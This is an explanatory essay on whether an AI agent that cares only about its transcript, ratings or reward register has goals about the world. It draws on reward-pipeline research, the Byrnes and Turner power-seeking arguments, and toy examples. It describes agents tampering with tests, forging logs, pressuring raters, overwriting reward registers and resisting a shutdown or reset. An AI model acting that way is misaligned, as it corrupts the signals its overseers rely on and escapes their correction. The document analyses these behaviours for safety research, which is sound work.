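# Is caring about transcripts, ratings or reward signals a goal about the world?

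## From an action to a reward: the things an agent might care about

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Many current agents run on a language model, a neural network that was first trained to continue text and then trained further. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

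Safety researchers want to know what such agents might come to care about, because an agent with its own aims for money, computers or institutions could pursue them against the people who run it. One reassuring possibility is that an agent cares only about its text, ratings or score. It is not obvious whether such an agent has a goal about the world, because texts, ratings and scores exist on machines and in people's heads, where other people can change or delete them. The answer depends a good deal on how the score is produced.

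### One patch, from the sandbox to the parameters

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a calendar library. The library's function for counting the days between two dates gives the wrong answer whenever the interval includes 29 February. The agent starts with a description of the bug and a copy of the code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it can run commands.

In *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), every action the agent takes is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), which the sandbox parses and executes. The same string is therefore both a piece of writing and a command with effects. Here the agent's policy (the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation) is the language model itself, with all its numerical parameters.

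The agent opens some files, runs the function on a few dates, edits three lines and stops. The edit is the patch. The software that connects the model to its tools has kept a log, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes as a conversation of many rounds interleaved with tool calls and tool results. This full record is the transcript. It contains the agent's own text and whatever users, tools and other systems sent back, including any error messages from the sandbox.

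Next, a rater, which is a person or model that judges the agent's output, reads the transcript and gives a rating. In this example, the rater is a second language model that answers 1 for a good patch and 0 for a bad one. *SWE-Critix* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a similar rater, which reads a coding agent's run and answers yes or no to whether the result passes its tests. The rater received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a judge model scores recordings of a working web page, together with its source code, against a checklist, and the score becomes the training reward. Judges that did not interact with the page were easy to sway with longer code, so the models in training learned to write more and more verbose code.

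Many developers use automatic tests instead of a rater, or combine the two. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement at Amazon. When the agent stops, the training software extracts the patch, applies it on a separate grading machine, runs the tests there and sends the reward to the part of the system that updates the model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the reward is 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise, and it arrives only after tens to hundreds of tool calls. The actions that share one reward make up an episode. In the calendar case, the false starts and the three good lines all get the same reward.

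These machines have ordinary technical problems. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 reference patches, the accepted fixes for their tasks, got different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the grading machine had no outgoing network access. In an earlier version of the system, an unrelated program on the same cluster could send commands to the sandboxes, and they point out that such access to a grading machine could change its files and the reward. One agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the training software now leaves such files out of the patch. The agent's bypass was a small case of tampering, which means changing how the reward is produced instead of doing the task the reward is meant to measure.

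Suppose nothing goes wrong and the rater answers 1. A message carries the rating to the training computer, which writes it into memory. The number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour is the reward signal, and the physical memory that stores it is the reward register. Everything between the agent's action and that register (logs, raters, scoring code, storage) is the reward channel. The same number may also be stored elsewhere. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) distinguishes the reward in the log files from the reward that training uses. An agent that edited only the log would not change its own training.

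Last comes the training step. The Amazon system compares several attempts at the same task. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, use a plain form of this comparison, each attempt's score minus the group's average:

A_i = s_i − (s_1 + … + s_m) / m

If three of eight attempts at the calendar fault score 1 and five score 0, the average is 0.375. Each success then has an A_i of +0.625 and each failure an A_i of −0.375. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all eight had scored 1, every A_i would be zero and the comparison would not change the parameters.

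### Preferences, utility and goals about the world

An agent could in principle care about any of the things along this route.

| Part of the example | What an agent might prefer |
|---|---|
| The calendar library | that it counts days correctly for its users |
| The patch and the agent's other text | that the text has a certain form or content |
| The transcript | that the whole record, tool results included, reads a certain way |
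| The rater | that the rater judges the patch to be good |
| The reward register | that it holds a 1 |
| The model's parameters | that training leaves the agent's present habits in place |

"Prefer" doesn't have to imply feelings. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" for a pattern inside an AI that favours whichever actions it believes will lead to some result X. They use this description to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network contains a part corresponding to beliefs. X can be very modest. One of their examples is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one.

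A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will follow an action, it weights each possible outcome's number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a careful patch has a 90% chance of being correct and a 70% chance of a good rating, because the rater dislikes long patches. For a quick patch, the chances are 40% and 80%. An agent whose utility is 1 when the library works and 0 when it does not will write the careful patch (0.9 against 0.4). If its utility is instead 1 when the register holds a 1 and 0 when it does not, it will write the quick patch (0.8 against 0.7). The agent is equally competent in both cases and differs only in what it prefers.

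Utility in this sense is also different from reward. Both are numbers that something maximises, but utility describes what the agent's choices aim at, whereas reward is what the training process computes.

A world-state goal is a preference about how things are in the world, however they came about. This is close to what Byrnes (2021) calls preferences over future states in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Someone with such a preference judges a course of action by the state of the world when it ends or long afterward, while other preferences can depend on what happens along the way. Wanting the calendar library to work is a clear world-state goal, because the agent gets what it wanted even if a human programmer fixes the fault first.

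Goals of this sort worry people because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. Someone who wants to build a cathedral and someone who wants to build a casino both need land, money and a permit. In the case of AI, Mallen and Shlegeris say that long-term power is useful for almost any long-term goal. So it matters whether "the register holds a 1" is the same kind of goal as "the library works".

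### Being trained on a signal, predicting it, preferring it

People discussing reward often conflate three claims about the calendar agent, each of which can be true without the next: a reward signal shaped the agent, something in the agent predicts the signal, and the agent wants the signal to be high.

Optimisation for a measure can shape a system entirely without giving it any objectives. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which engineers have optimised heavily. A trained agent may well have objectives, but they can differ from the measure used to train it. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right.

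Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, explains how reward can shape a model that never sees it. The model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores them, and an update changes the model's parameters. The score never appears in anything the model reads. Ringer compares this to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. After enough generations there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Engineers could show a model its score, as a commenter on the essay notes, but they usually don't. Mikulik draws a stronger conclusion from the same fact, that a policy cannot be pursuing something it has no direct access to. That doesn't seem to follow, because people work for a reputation after death that they will never observe, and a model that has read about reinforcement learning can form beliefs about a reward it never sees.

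There is good evidence that systems can predict reward, which is different from caring about it. Yao and colleagues have a judge model look at an unfinished run and estimate its final reward. The target is the probability, given the run so far, that the finished patch will pass its tests. The judge scores signs such as whether the agent has located the relevant code or checked that its edit broke nothing else. Its forecasts were rough. In the training experiments, its scores agreed with the final test results on about 60–65% of pairs. But even a perfect forecaster of this kind would have no preference for passing patches, because it only estimates the odds that another agent's work will pass.

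The prediction can also sit inside the model that does the work. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small probe to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer to a maths problem would be correct, before the model had written any of the answer. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer carried nearly all the information the probe used. The model also seems to need those neurons, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. Silencing the top 1% of them in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. Although the title refers to reward, the probe predicts whether the answer will be right. A model could track that without caring about reward, just as a student can care about getting an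 answer right without thinking of the mark, so the finding doesn't show that the model wants a register to hold a 1.

To find out whether an agent prefers the signal or the task, we have to look at choices where it can get one without the other. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Real coding tasks contain such choices by accident. Yan and colleagues found two tasks in a standard benchmark whose tests passed an empty patch. An agent that knew this could submit nothing and get a reward of 1. Suppose the calendar task had that flaw, and the grading machine would fail the real repair because it had no network connection. An agent that cared about the library would submit the repair anyway.

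A looser and more widely used notion is the reward-seeker, an agent that chooses actions by what it believes will be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its rater or reward process and acts on its beliefs about that process. A model that earns high reward without such a representation does not qualify. The definition covers agents that want approval for its own sake and agents that want it as a means, such as to avoid modification. Researchers disagree about how often training produces either kind, and Turner argues in his essay that reward will generally not be a trained agent's main aim.

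If the rater is competent and the tests are sound, an agent that cares about the library and one that cares about the register may submit the same three lines. The distinction still matters because, as a follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

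### Two intuitions

It may seem reassuring if an agent cares only about its text or its score. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of why chat assistants are so humanlike, the first phase of training teaches a model to be something like an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". If such a system cares only about more text, or a number attached to the text, it seems to have no reason to care about power stations or elections. If it wanted a higher number, the easiest way to get one would seem to be to change the number itself. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host argues that rewriting a line of one's own code should take less sophistication than taking over the world, so perhaps we should expect that first.

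Cohen, a researcher on the expected behaviour of advanced agents, has the opposite reaction, based on how the reward physically reaches the agent. In his example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera films the box, and software reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Anyone can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The agent could also set the reward in its own memory to the maximum, but that memory is part of a computer, which people could switch off if they noticed. On this view, the score was always part of the world and can go wrong like other things in it. Cohen goes on to draw alarming conclusions, which rest on several assumptions, including that the agent plans over long periods.

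Suppose the rater has given the calendar agent a 1, the register holds that score, and the sandbox is still running. A technician can reset the training computer at any time. The disagreement is over whether an agent that cares only about its score has any reason to mind a reset.

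## Does being physical make something a world-state goal?

Someone who thinks the agent would mind the reset could argue as follows.

1. Transcripts, ratings and the numbers in reward registers are physical. They consist of charges in memory chips or, with a human rater, of states of a brain.
2. An agent that prefers a good transcript or a high rating therefore prefers that some physical thing be in one state and not another.
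3. A preference that a physical thing be in a certain state is a world-state goal.
4. A world-state goal gives an agent a reason to control whatever the goal is about, and to stop others from disturbing it.

An agent that cares only about its score would then have a reason to control the rater, the training computer and the technician.

Transcripts, ratings and reward signals are physical, but so is everything else an agent could care about. Typing a bracket is a physical event in a processor, and playing a bar of music softly is a physical event in a piano. Yet a pianist who wants to play the bar softly has no reason to lock the piano afterwards.

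The second and third premises use "state" in two ways. For example, a student may want the examiner to read her essay and give it a good mark. The mark is ink on paper, but she doesn't want a forged one. If the state of the paper includes how the ink got there, she prefers a physical state, as the second premise requires. But the third premise then fails, because she cares how the mark came about and so doesn't have a world-state goal. If "state" means only the present arrangement of the ink, the third premise holds but the second fails, because she cares about more than the arrangement. Some agents may care only about the arrangement, but we would need a separate reason to think that a given agent is one of them.

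The fourth premise is closer to the truth, but it assumes that the agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses based on them. An agent that had only learned a habit of writing the kind of patch raters like would have no reason to plan to control anyone.

### Four ways to care about a good score

"It only cares about its score" could describe at least four different calendar agents. The table lists some things such an agent might do and whether each would achieve the agent's goal.

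| What the agent does | It wants to write a correct patch now | It wants the stored transcript to show a successful repair | It wants it to be true that a rater would approve if asked | It wants the register to hold a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the library | yes | yes | yes, if the rater is competent | yes, if the rater is competent |
| Pads a bad patch with impressive comments | no | no | yes, if the rater falls for it | yes, if the rater falls for it |
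| Submits a bad patch and edits the log to show passing tests | no | yes | only if the rater would read the edited log | only if the rating comes after the edit |
| Pressures or retrains the rater | no | no | depends on which rater it has in mind | yes |
| Writes a 1 into the register | no | no | no | yes |

The agent's desire to write a correct patch now is an act preference. Nothing it does later can help satisfy that preference, because by then it has either written the patch or it hasn't. The agent can still do damage if its idea of correctness is poor. For instance, it might believe that every year divisible by four is a leap year and get 1900 wrong, which would be an honest mistake. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe instruction-following depends mostly on a preference of this general sort, the AI's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour, which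 applies to the actions themselves and not to long-term outcomes. The word "now" matters because an agent that wanted to write as much correct code as possible over the next year would have a reason to keep running, and so to mind if the technician stopped it.

The agent that cares about the stored transcript has many more options. It can delete error messages, make extra copies of a flattering log or keep the technician away from the disk. It could also meet its goal without a calendar library, by storing a convincing record of a repair that never happened.

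If the agent wants it to be true that a rater would approve if asked, a 1 in the register is worthless to it, and so is making sure that somebody asks. Deceiving the rater would work. Pressure on the rater would work only if the agent has in mind the rater as it will be afterwards, and not the rater as it is today. (People who propose training AI systems on approval, actual or hypothetical, have to make the same choice.)

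Caring about the score that someone actually records can also mean two things. An agent that wants the rater to give a 1 can flatter, threaten or replace the rater, but it gains nothing by writing the number itself. An agent that wants the register to hold a 1 can do any of those things or write the 1 directly. Kumar, in *All of Ramana Kumar's Comments + Replies*, asked what was wrong with saying that a simple reward for winning at tic-tac-toe captured what he wanted. A correspondent answered that a model could set the reward to +1, or show itself a winning position over and over, without playing tic-tac-toe in any real sense.

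All of these agents want something physical. Their options besides honest work range from nothing at all to replacing the rater.

### Preferences about the future, and the rest

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separates preferences about future states from all other preferences, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A restaurant customer with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to swap it for a mushroom pizza, then another cent to swap back. Each round costs two cents and leaves the customer with the pizza they started with. This is self-defeating if the customer cares which pizza they end up eating. But Byrnes points out that the customer might enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, in which case the swaps are cheap entertainment. Someone watching couldn't tell which of these preferences the customer had.

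Another of his examples is closer to the worry about AI. "The humans will eventually wind up in control" is purely about the future, so an AI could bring it about by taking power now and handing it back much later. "The humans will remain in control" rules out that plan because it also concerns the time in between.

In later comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes says that a preference can be purely about future states even if it concerns several dates, such as what the universe is like in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD. He also thinks that instrumental convergence depends only on whether a preference is purely about future states, not on whether it refers to the agent. If he is right, an agent that wants its *own* register to hold a 1 is no less prone to instrumental convergence than one that wants some register to hold a 1.

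It is tempting to reply that both sorts of preference are about the physical world, one about how it ends up and the other about its whole course. That is correct but tells us very little, for a reason that Byrnes takes from a 2018 essay by Rohin Shah, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. If a utility function can assign numbers to whole histories of the universe, then any behaviour whatsoever is optimal for some utility function. Suppose the calendar agent ignores the bug and types the letter q four hundred times. For any history h, define

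U(h) = 1 if the agent types q four hundred times in h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent has maximised U perfectly. Anyone could write a similar function for an agent that repairs the library, or for one that does nothing. So we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function over physical histories. In particular, knowing this gives us no reason to expect the agent to target the rater.

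Preferences about histories may still be dangerous. A commenter objected to Byrnes that Turner had found they produce even more power-seeking than preferences about states. That result concerns what such preferences tend to favour, so it is compatible with Shah's point that at least one of them fits any given behaviour.

*A confusion about preference orderings* objects to whole histories on more practical grounds. Nobody ever chooses between two complete specifications of the rest of their life, and anyone who did would have to work out a ranking from their preferences about separate events. The same is presumably true of an AI agent, so to predict its behaviour we would want to know its more ordinary preferences, such as whether it minds a false entry in the log or having put pressure on the rater.

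It also matters how far ahead the agent looks. Byrnes compares an agent that cares how the world will be in ten years with one that cares how it will be in five seconds. Even without knowing what the ten-year agent wanted, an observer could guess that it wanted something about the future, because it would almost certainly be gathering power. The five-second agent would show much less sign of wanting something about the future, especially if its preferences changed every five seconds. An agent that cared only about what it was doing at the moment would show no sign of it.

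Byrnes thinks powerful AI needs preferences about the distant future but can have other preferences as well, as people do. In his sketch, an AI scores each plan on how many paperclips it will lead to and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the two scores. A critic in the comments thought this far too vague to rely on. The critic suggested that an agent may be useful only insofar as its preferences are about how the universe unfolds, and that the parts of the agent with those preferences might exploit the other parts. Neither gave a worked example, so it remains unclear how well a mixture of preferences would hold up in a very capable agent.

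### The logbook

A stored transcript makes it harder to separate the future from the past, because it is a present object that describes past events. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that states contain records, so the state of the world long after an action may depend on what happened during the action. The commenter imagined a world with an "author's logbook" that records every event. An agent that cared about the whole course of events could instead act on a preference about what the book will contain in the far future. The commenter added that this substitution works only while the book stays accurate, but thought it impossible to alter all of the real world's many records consistently and in secret.

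Byrnes replied that if the agent can hack the book, it will, and this looks like the ordinary pursuit of a goal about the future. If the book is perfect and nobody can breach it, he thinks it stops being useful to call this a preference about the future. The agent then has a preference about history, which its designers happened to implement with a book, and it will look less like a goal-seeker. Byrnes doubted that anyone would build an AI around a literal logbook, though an agent that cared about its stored transcript would come fairly close.

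Real logs are neither wide open nor perfect. Suppose the agent wants the log to show a working patch at the end of the month, and its careful patches work 90% of the time. It can forge an entry with a probability of success p, and a failed forgery means no good entry. Forging *instead* of working then pays only if p is above 0.9. But the agent could also do the work first and forge only if the patch fails, when it has nothing to lose. Its chance of a good entry is then

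0.9 + 0.1 × p

which beats honest work alone for any p above zero. So a good lock on the log makes the agent forge less often, but only a perfect lock, or some cost for trying, takes the reason away. The log is just as physical whichever lock it has.

Even with a perfect log, the agent would still have some reasons to seek control. If it wants a history in which no rater ever finds fault with it, it can't fake the entries, but it can intimidate the raters into never finding fault. How much a perfect log makes the agent look less like a goal-seeker therefore depends on which history it wants.

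The commenter's point about the many records also depends on what the agent cares about. If it cares about one file, the backups and the rater's memory matter to it only because they might expose a forgery. If it cares that all the records agree, forgery is nearly hopeless, and the practical way to get good records is to do good work.

In the same reply, Byrnes took the idea that every preference is about something physical to its extreme. The basic laws of physics are reversible in time, so the exact state of every particle at one moment fixes both the past and the future. A ranking of possible states of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 is therefore equivalent to a ranking of possible histories up to that midnight. Even a preference for telling the truth right now could be rewritten as an "unfathomably complicated" preference about where all the atoms will be in 2050. Byrnes regards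 this equivalence as an irrelevant technicality. An agent with that preference would just tell the truth, and would not appear to be working towards a goal for 2050.

The equivalence creates a problem for the physicality argument. If each exact arrangement of atoms has only one possible past, an agent that wanted one exact arrangement could reach it by only one route, because any other route would leave the atoms somewhere else. Forgery becomes possible only when the agent wants something less specific, such as "the log shows passing tests", which a real test run and a quick edit can both bring about. So the shortcut is possible because the description is coarse, not because it describes physical things.

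### Policies and their consequences

The commenter who brought up Turner's result also tried to define exactly when a preference is about consequences. Start with the broadest kind of preference, which gives a number u(π) to every policy π that someone might run. Such a preference can depend on anything. The commenter's deliberately silly example was a wish that one particular parameter in the neural network be as high as possible. Running a policy produces a history, which we can write as d(π). The preference is consequentialist if there is some function v, defined on histories, such that

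u(π) = v(d(π))

for every policy. The policy then matters only through what happens when someone runs it.

Suppose one version of the calendar agent would overwrite the register if it came across the password, and another version would not. Neither comes across it, and both write the same patch. Their histories contain the same outside events, so a preference about those events that fits the formula must rank them equally. Most people would still rather employ the second version. The commenter thought that being able to switch an AI off also depends on what would happen, since we want it to be true that the AI *would* turn off if we tried. A preference for histories in which the button press and the shutdown both happen or neither does would instead give the AI a reason to manipulate us into pressing the button or leaving it alone. "A rater would approve if asked" is also a claim about what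 would happen, and when nobody asks, the rater's answer is not an event in the history.

The definition has a problem, which the commenter also noticed. The agent's parameters are stored on a physical machine, so a complete history of the universe includes them. One could work out the policy from the beginning of that history, so even the silly preference about one parameter would fit the formula. This is a more technical version of the physicality argument that everything about the agent is somewhere in the world and therefore counts as a consequence.

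The commenter answered that this would not work in practice because it involves self-reference. Suppose that in the best possible history, the AI plays a repeated game by tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies, finds that tit-for-tat ranks highest and adopts it is running a large search that outputs the same moves as simple tit-for-tat, and a complete history would show the difference. So the AI cannot reach the top-ranked history by searching for it. The commenter expected that, for practical purposes, an AI's model of the world would treat the AI as somewhat separate from everything else.

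That expectation may not hold for the agents people now build. A coding agent that has read about its own training can think of its parameters as a file on a disk, and a preference about that file could work like a preference about any other file. We can't use the formula to work out what the agent treats as part of the world, so we have to settle that before applying it.

Byrnes asked how the definition would handle an agent that only ever wiggles its arm, whatever the situation. He would not call that agent consequentialist. The commenter replied that "consequentialist" describes the process that does the choosing better than it describes the agent. A programmer might choose the arm-wiggling code for its consequences, but the code itself doesn't compare actions, so it has no preference among consequences.

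The commenter also gave two separate reasons why arguments for power-seeking can fail. If an agent cares only about the very near future, power does not help it get what it cares about. If it cares about something other than consequences, power cannot control some of what it values.

### Three conditions

An agent that cares about some item, such as a log entry or the number in a register, has a reason to reach past its task and take control of that item when three things are true:

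1. The agent plans, choosing its actions by their predicted effect on the item.
2. There is a second route to the item, apart from the work the task calls for, and the agent can take it.
3. The agent's preference counts the item as achieved when it comes about by that second route.

Without planning, a register is only a place where training stores a number. In the tic-tac-toe exchange, Kumar's correspondent describes an extreme case involving the loss, a number that training pushes down, much as it pushes reward up. The correspondent wrote that a model that searched over plans to keep the number in its loss register as low as possible on average over time would kill everyone and tamper with the register. The correspondent also called it unrealistic to assume that a model would search this way. Whether or not that is right, the alarming conclusion depends on the search, because an identical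 register would be harmless in a model that did no such search.

If there is no second route, the agent's only option is to do the work, as it is for Byrnes's agent with the unbreachable book.

The physicality argument leaves out the third condition, which can distinguish two agents that want the same chip in the same state. The careful patch had a 70% chance of a good rating and the quick patch 80%. If writing directly into the register works 95% of the time, an agent whose utility is 1 whenever the register holds a 1 will tamper (0.95 against 0.8). A second agent has a utility of 1 only if the register holds a 1 *and* the rater put it there after reading an unaltered transcript. Tampering is worth 0 to this agent, so it submits the quick patch.

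The second agent isn't fully trustworthy. It still exploits the rater's dislike of long patches, and its preference doesn't rule out threatening the rater. A preference can rule out some routes to a high rating and leave others open, so we have to check each one.

Byrnes argues that a preference can exclude a shortcut even though the agent's own standard for what counts is physical and the agent could tamper with it. The example is Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest and whose concept of a saved rainforest is in her head. A commenter had suggested that a planning AI with a similar internal standard would find ways to fool it. Byrnes answers that this misdescribes Sally. She would turn down a machine that made her believe she had saved the rainforest without the effort of saving it, because she wants the forest itself to be saved.

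He admits there is a related, harder problem. Sally and a colleague may both want to save the rainforest but disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count. Similarly, an agent that wants "a fair rating" might have its own view of whether a rating is fair when the rater was tired or had read a transcript the agent carefully arranged. So the third condition can be partly met, and in unusual situations people may not know in advance whether it is met.

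Being physical is relevant only to the second condition, and it doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. People can usually change a physical thing in more than one way, so second routes are common. But the agent's typing at noon was also a physical event, and by one o'clock nobody can change what it typed, only the records of it.

When a technician is about to reset the training computer, whether the agent has a reason to object depends largely on when its goal has to be met. If it wants the register to hold a 1 tomorrow, plans for that, and doesn't care how the 1 survives, then locking the technician out is another way to get what it wants, so it has a reason to prevent the reset. If it only wanted the register to hold a 1 when the episode ended, the reset comes too late to affect that. An agent that only wanted to write a correct patch has already written it, so the reset doesn't threaten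 its goal either.

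## What the mathematics says about histories, observations and states

Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so nobody can show that every possible preference leads an agent to seek control. Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, has instead asked what share of all possible rankings of a given set of outcomes favour keeping control. The answer depends heavily on whether the outcomes are full histories, sequences of observations or states of the world.

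### Relabelling the outcomes

An agent can open one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose between B and C. If its utilities for A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, it opens the first door. These three numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. A gets the 5 in two of them and B or C gets it in the other four, so the agent would open the second door in four of the six cases. Any three different numbers would give the same split.

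In general, if one choice leads to a single outcome and another gives the agent its pick of n others, at least n/(n + 1) of the relabelled versions rank the second choice at least as high as the first. This is because the larger set is more likely to contain the agent's favourite outcome. Similarly, chess programmers have found that a program that scores positions at random still plays better the further ahead it searches, because it ends up in positions where it has many legal moves, which is useful in chess.

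Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a result of this kind for agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it always made the best choices, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence, so the formula subtracts it. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

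In one of their examples, the agent can enter either of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. For any reward function, most of the versions produced by relabelling the states make it best to avoid shutdown. The theorem applies only if some relabelling turns the futures available after shutdown into a part of the futures available in a room. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result from agents that choose perfectly to a range of cruder decision procedures.

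Turner later noticed that the argument doesn't need states or rewards. It works for any finite set of outcomes, provided the agent gives each one a utility and maximises expected utility. So we can hold the agent's situation fixed and change only what counts as an outcome.

### Fifty flips of a pixel

In Turner's main example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels through a webcam. It acts 50 times, each time choosing a pixel to flip. If it chooses pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that it goes on choosing pixels but its choices no longer change the image. If it chooses pixel 2 first, each of its other 49 choices flips a pixel.

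Suppose first that the agent's utility depends only on its observation history, the sequence of images it sees. Only one sequence can follow pixel 1, while 10,000^49, or 10^196, can follow pixel 2. So out of every 10^196 + 1 relabelled versions of any such utility function, at least 10^196 rank pixel 2 at least as high as pixel 1.

Losing only some control gives a similar result. Suppose pixel 1 left the agent able to flip only two pixels from then on. It could still produce 2^49 sequences, about 5.6 × 10^14. But the 10^196 sequences available with full control contain more than 10^181 separate copies of that smaller set, so the agent would strictly prefer the restriction under fewer than one in 10^181 relabelled versions.

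If the utility depends on the action-observation history, which also records which pixels the agent chose, the two first moves lead to equally many histories. A dead agent sees the same images whatever it does, but it can still choose pixels in 10^196 different orders, and each order makes a different history. For any utility function that favours pixel 2, swapping the values of the histories that follow each first move gives one that favours pixel 1, and vice versa. So exactly as many relabelled versions favour dying as staying alive. Turner expects the best behaviour for a randomly chosen utility function of this sort to look like random twitching.

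Utilities over states fall in between. Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels and gives the agent a reward at each step that depends only on the current image. The last image stays on the screen forever, so it alone determines the long-run average reward. Turner counts one possible final image for a dead agent and 16 for a living one, which gives a share of at least 16/17, or 94%. (That share seems slightly too high. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, and only 8 of the 16 images can appear at the last step. The share is then 8/9, or 89%.) For observation histories in the same small example, the count is 4^49, about 3 × 10^29, against 1.

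### Three steps with a rating display

A smaller example is closer to the case of the calendar agent. A display shows a rating of 0 or 1. A light next to it is green when the agent controls the display and red when a human rater does. At the first step, the agent either keeps control or hands it to the rater. At the second and third steps, the agent types *a* or *b*. If the agent has control, *a* makes the display show 1 and *b* makes it show 0. If the rater has control, the display shows 0 both times, whatever the agent types.

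| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after handing over | Outcomes after keeping control | Share of relabelled versions favouring control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The history of the display | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The final display | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the agent can type *aa*, *ab*, *ba* or *bb* whether or not it controls the display, so there are four transcripts with control and four without. If all eight have different utilities, they can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and keeping control is better in 20,160 of them. In the second row, handing over control always produces a red light with 0 and then 0, while keeping it allows a green light with any of four patterns. Keeping control is better in 96 of the 120 possible orders of these five outcomes. In the third row, the final display is red with a 0, green with a 0 or green with a 1, and keeping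 control is better in four of the six orders.

The agent has the same abilities and the display works the same way in every row. An agent that loses the display can no longer influence the ratings, but it can still write four different things, and a preference over full transcripts can distinguish between them.

A complete transcript is an action-observation history, and a series of ratings is an observation history. The number now in a register is part of a state, and so is a stored copy of the transcript, which someone could edit. A random preference over complete transcripts is neutral about control, whereas most preferences over series of ratings favour it, even though "it only cares about its transcript" and "it only cares about its ratings" sound equally modest.

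### A higher score is not a random preference

The share of one half describes a whole family of utility functions, but any given agent has only one. If an agent wants the display to show as many 1s as possible, we can write its utility over full transcripts as 2 for the transcript in which it keeps control and types *aa*, 1 for each of the two in which it keeps control and types *ab* or *ba*, and 0 for the other five. Half the relabelled versions of this function favour handing over the display, but the function itself favours keeping it, because the agent can get 2 by keeping control and only 0 by handing over. So the neutral result gives no reason for reassurance about an agent that wants a higher recorded score, even though that agent has a preference over transcripts.

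Many of the relabelled versions are also very odd. One gives its top value to handing over control and then typing *b* followed by *a*, and it's hard to see why anyone would train an agent to want that. Turner has made a similar point about games such as Pac-Man, where the player gets points for eating dots. Most relabellings of that objective would reward unrelated screens that no designer would choose. Realistic objectives depend on a few features of what happens. If the only feature is the number of 1s, there is nothing to relabel, and all that matters is whether the agent wants more 1s or fewer.

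The high shares in the other rows don't settle the question for a particular agent either. One in five of the relabelled preferences over display histories ranks the red light first, and developers might deliberately train an agent to have such a preference.

The example also assumed that the agent sees only the display. A language-model agent normally sees its own earlier text when it writes the next line. If each observation includes what the agent just typed, the four ways of typing after a handover produce four different observation histories, and the count is again 4 against 4. If the final observation includes the whole log, the third row also becomes 4 against 4. The same happens with states of the world if the agent can see everything and no two sequences of actions end in the same state.

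But the agent's *preference* doesn't have to depend on everything it can see. An agent might reread every word it has written and still care only about the digits on the display. If so, the four histories that follow a handover are all worth the same to it, and the relevant count is still 1 against 4. To use these results, we need to know which differences between outcomes the agent would be indifferent to, and we can't learn that from a description of its inputs.

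### Later choices and chance

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gets a neutral result by another method, which is to draw at random the unknown desires of an imagined superintelligent agent called Sia. Gallow assumes that no possible world is more likely to please Sia than any other, that her liking for each world is as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount, and that her likings for different worlds are independent. For any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow mostly lets Sia care about the choice itself as well as its results, so two options never lead to the same world. Two options never produce the same full transcript either, because the transcript includes what the agent did.

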